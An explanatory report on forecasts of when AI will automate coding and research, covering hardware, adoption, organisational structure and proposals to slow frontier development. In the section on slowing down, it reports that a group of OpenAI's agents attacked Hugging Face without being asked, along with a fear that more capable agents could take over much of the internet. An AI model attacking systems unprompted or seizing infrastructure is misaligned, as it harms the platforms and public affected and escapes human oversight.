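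Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to predict when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They call AI at that level an Automated Coder. Their full model still measured progress in effective compute, but they estimated how much an Automated Coder would need in three ways: from the length of task AI can complete, from the revenue of AI companies, and, their preferred method, from coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI).

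A simpler version of the uplift method has three inputs and no hardware term. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Uplift minus one would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the date would be November 2027. Hardware affects this forecast only by helping to determine how fast uplift grows.

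Three months later, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The chance of such a large speedup by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their August model.

All the forecasters in the group now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher, one that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

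| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff-reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic keeps automating its research at the recent rate | late 2027 |
| Each gain in capability keeps adding more to productivity than the last | July or December 2027 |
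| August model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | median February 2027 |

Most of these methods use recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The bottom row relies on the few runs of the August model that matched METR's finding, but a model that makes the observed result so unlikely may be wrong in other ways. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

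Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt the forecast. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that faster AI research may not lead quickly to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also doubts the productivity figures, arguing that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their compute to avoid reverting to an older model, rather than to avoid working without AI. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speedup of about 1.3-fold per researcher and only 10–12% in overall progress.

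Others accept the direction of the update but not its size. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Cotra, who now works at METR, has said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But she also thinks the debate urgently needs more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

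### The role that hardware still has

A forecast for 2027 leaves little time for a slowdown in chip technology to matter. If chip price-performance stayed flat for a year instead of growing 1.4-fold, a company with a fixed budget would end the year with 71% of the compute it would otherwise have had. By Redwood Research's formula, algorithmic research would then run about 14% slower.

The quantity of chips may matter more than their quality. Tadepalli points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute as a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Under Redwood's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to the old trend multiplies the rate of overall progress by 1.24. Experiment compute would have to be about 2.7 times its trend to explain half of a 1.9-fold acceleration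 on a multiplicative scale. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether it grew that much. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends more on a growing supply of chips than the AI Futures Project's forecast implies.

Chips also limit how quickly a company can use its discoveries. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model so that a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a new AI with it. This change made very sudden jumps in capability less likely in the model's forecasts.

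Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the effect of hardware on the pace of research from the question of whether AI's improvements to itself compound. They compound if

**R = χ × a / σ > 1**

where a measures how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75, and each improvement leads to a smaller one. If χ rose to 0.9 and nothing else changed, R would be 1.35, and improvements would build on each other. The amount of compute does not appear in the formula. In the basic model, more chips make research faster without changing whether gains compound.

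Physical capacity still limits which AI anyone can run. Burtsev assumes for illustration that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that the supply of effective compute grows about 28% a year. Headroom is the compute available when the software is good enough for AGI, divided by the compute AGI needs. In the scenario below, the software reaches superintelligence 11.8 years after it is good enough for AGI. The delays follow from these assumptions, except that the last column replaces 28% growth with the 2.5-fold yearly growth in AI chip sales that Epoch AI has measured.

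| Headroom | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence | Delay to superintelligence if supply grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | none |
| 2 | none | 3.8 years | none |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years | none |

If the supply stopped growing at that moment, a headroom of 8 would be enough for AGI but not for superintelligence, and a headroom of 0.75 would not be enough for either. Better algorithms could still lower the requirement. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts. The illustration also leaves out experiments, and a chip shortage could weaken the feedback itself by limiting them.

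Hardware affects the late end of a forecast most. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Halstead gave the same chance by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. These forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible, so the late dates presumably reflect technical and economic obstacles. If AGI takes that long, spending will probably have levelled off well before it arrives, and further growth in compute will depend much more on better chips.

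## How forecasts treat organisations and institutions

Companies, regulators and customers affect how quickly AI develops and spreads, but forecasters usually represent their effects with a single number or an assumption. A forecaster can multiply the speed of research by some factor, estimate the chance that something derails progress, make the forecast conditional on an event not happening, or add a delay between a new capability and its widespread use.

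The AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a multiplier that poor coordination inside a company would lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave separate probabilities of avoiding derailment by regulation, wars and other events, and these multiply to 38%. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 on the condition that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Forecasts of AI's economic effects can add a delay for the time businesses take to adopt new tools.

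### One factor, four results

Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability is equally likely to arrive anytime from the start of 2027 to the end of 2034, and that widespread use will follow six years later. A government then proposes a licensing rule for AI, and the forecaster represents it with the figure 25%. The figure could mean that research runs 25% slower, that the rule has a 25% chance of blocking the capability for good, or that adoption runs 25% slower. The forecaster could also assume that the government drops the rule.

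| How the forecaster includes the rule | Median date for the capability | Chance of the capability by 2040 | Median date for widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | end of 2030 | 100% | end of 2036 |
| Research runs 25% slower | April 2032 | 100% | April 2038 |
| 25% chance of blocking the capability | April 2032 | 75% | April 2038 |
| Condition that there is no rule | end of 2030 | 100%, if there is no rule | end of 2036 |
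| Adoption runs 25% slower | end of 2030 | 100% | end of 2038 |

Slower research stretches the eight-year range to 10.7 years, so the median moves from 4 years to 5.3. A 25% chance of blocking the capability cuts the probability of arrival in each year by a quarter, so the cumulative probability also takes 5.3 years to reach 50%. With slower research the capability still arrives by September 2037 at the latest, but with possible blocking it may never arrive. Readers therefore cannot tell from the median alone whether a forecaster expects institutions to slow progress or thinks they might halt it.

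A forecast may assume that a certain rule will not pass. This condition does not change the forecast date, but readers who overlook it will think the forecast is more certain than it is. If the rule has a one-in-four chance of passing, the forecast leaves out a quarter of the possibilities.

### Effects and capability

The best-known argument that institutions will set the pace is about AI's effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly AI transforms society will be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in AI's capabilities. The essay announced STABL, a non-profit they are founding to study such bottlenecks. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They see this as a reason to ask how regulators could make testing faster, and they criticise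 people who defend existing institutions for their own sake.

Narayanan and Kapoor put forward an earlier version in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separated inventing AI methods from developing products and from people's decisions to use them, and argued that each stage has its own speed limits. They expected transformative effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They called this the median outcome but gave no probabilities.

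Part of their evidence came from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or insurance risk. Most of these relied on decades-old statistical methods. Another example was a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions cautious, and regulators often require them to be.

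None of this implies that AI will stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their main claim is compatible with AGI arriving in 2030 and having modest economic effects until the 2040s. Conversely, Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's AI could support years of innovation and growth even if development of the most advanced models stopped now.

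Narayanan and Kapoor did make a separate argument about capability. They wrote that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and had neglected neural networks for decades. They cited a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The transformer has dominated AI for most of a decade, so new ideas may be having the same trouble in AI.

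This is a plausible reason for slower progress, and it resembles the risk that all the large laboratories will adopt the same approach. But citation patterns are indirect evidence, as the dispute over large and small research teams shows. It also does little harm for researchers to crowd around one idea while that idea keeps producing better models.

### Research automated inside a few companies

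The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the "AI 2027" scenario. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, rather than hospitals and courts. The users who matter most to the project's forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can start using a new model at once. If AI automates research inside those companies, capabilities could rise very quickly while most other businesses barely change.

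The two groups also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor used self-driving cars as an example of a safety limit, since developers needed two decades of gradually harder driving to collect enough data. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how little AI learns from each example. Better methods could shorten the delay. The reply is a good objection to treating two decades as a fixed limit, but it does not show how soon AI will learn as efficiently as people do. Some experiments, such as drug trials, would still take time however well AI learned from them.

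The rapid growth of Claude's role in Anthropic's research during 2026 supports the AI Futures Project's claim about adoption inside AI companies. It is less clear that AI can do all parts of research. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that cannot produce a good paper alone can still make a researcher much faster. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and repeated acceptances would be strong evidence against their position.

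Researchers also disagree about what happens after AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Kapoor and colleagues think people who expect this often ignore organisational and political bottlenecks. No existing AI is capable enough to test either view.

### How slow adoption could slow capability

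AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on whether one counts users or hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI rarely, so it accounted for just 0.5–3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points.

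Those figures imply that people were about 25% more productive while using AI. If they had used it for half of all work hours with the same benefit, productivity would have risen by 12.5%. In 2024, the few hours people spent using AI limited its effect more than the number of users did.

The AI Futures Project pointed to much higher figures for particular professions. In one survey, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in another the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these professionals started using AI without waiting for their employers' approval. These surveys also count occasional users, so they do not measure how many hours people spend using AI. The forecasters replied that hours are a poor measure because one short conversation can influence an important decision. They suggested measuring how much people are willing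 to pay for AI instead.

Adoption affects AI capability through developers' revenue. If businesses are slow to find uses for AI, developers earn less, investors become more cautious, and developers buy fewer chips for training and experiments. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues began using AI companies' revenue as one way to estimate when AI would automate coding. Revenue is a useful signal, though it also depends on prices and competition.

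Suppose a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, its revenue triples every year, and compute per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. Its compute then grows about fourfold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year and takes 2.8 years to rise 1,000-fold. If slow adoption cuts revenue growth from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, compute only about doubles each year, and the same rise takes 3.9 years. The delay would be longer if having less compute also slowed the search for better algorithms.

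Slow adoption would not hold back AI progress immediately. Investors pay for chips in advance, so spending can grow faster than revenue as long as they expect adoption to catch up. Weak demand could even help research at first, because developers could run experiments on chips they had bought to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026, so slow adoption had not yet left it short of money.

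### Slowing down on purpose

Institutions can also limit AI deliberately. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

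He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that this did not mean halting progress, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It has since said it is giving six METR staff employee-like access. Mother Jones comments, however, that this is still far from the independence required of bank examiners.

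Rival company heads Sam Altman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

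Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other politicians wanted stronger measures. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), the US congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on AI that improves itself.

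Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a joint limit on how fast they improve their products could look like a cartel. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objected to a few large companies writing the rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar concerns among lawmakers.

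Some antitrust experts thought a waiver was unnecessary because existing law already allows companies to cooperate against catastrophic risks. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it. But sharing safety information is easier to defend than agreeing to delay better models. Within days of the proposal, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The legal risk applies mainly to private agreements, not to a company that slows down alone or to companies following a law that binds them all.

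On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment.

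Others would go further. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would have the United States and China pause development of the most advanced AI for a couple of years. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable.

These measures would affect progress differently. The table assumes that a company finishes a new model every 180 days and makes no progress during a waiting period.

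| Measure | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| Postponing one model by six weeks | One-time delay, with no lasting change in pace |
| 14-day wait after each model | 7% slower |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | 25–33% slower |
| Pause of about two years | Temporary halt |
| Permanent ban on superintelligent AI | Legal bound on capability |

The percentages are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Even so, a 90-day wait could slow progress more than a freeze in chip performance would over the next year or two.

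All of these limits depend on enforcement. The White House now has an accord on superintelligence, but its commitments are voluntary, and Amodei argues that even one company abandoning them would endanger the public. A national law would solve that problem within one country but would not bind foreign developers, which is partly why Amodei also wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such export controls would make hardware supply a limit set by governments.

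### Company structure in forecasts

Forecasters pay much less attention to Conway's law than to regulation or adoption. Bio Anchors, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, *GATE* and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten steps have no input for how a company divides its teams, or for whether that division suits the AI it is trying to build. The methods Lifland and colleagues list in their November update have no such input either.

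A few forecasting tools come close to modelling organisation. The parallelisation penalty depends only on the number of researchers, so it is the same for a well-organised laboratory and a badly organised one of equal size. The extra cost of rapid expansion in *GATE* comes from construction times, not from organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about researchers crowding around popular ideas concerns how a field organises itself, but they did not quantify it.

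Burtsev's formula for self-improvement leaves the most room for an organisational effect. Its term χ is the share of each gain that survives until deployment, and with Burtsev's example values for the other terms, improvements compound only if χ is above 0.67. A company that lost 10% of each gain would be well above that threshold (χ = 0.9), while one that lost 40% because its teams blocked or duplicated each other's work would be below it (χ = 0.6). Burtsev does not model team structure, and nobody has measured how much it changes χ.

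Forecasts can often reasonably leave out organisational structure. A forecast that extrapolates Anthropic's recent progress already includes the effects of the company's meetings, team boundaries and duplicated work, because they slowed that progress. A separate penalty would count them twice. The omission matters only if those effects change, for instance because a company doubles its staff, merges its laboratories or hands most of its research to agents.
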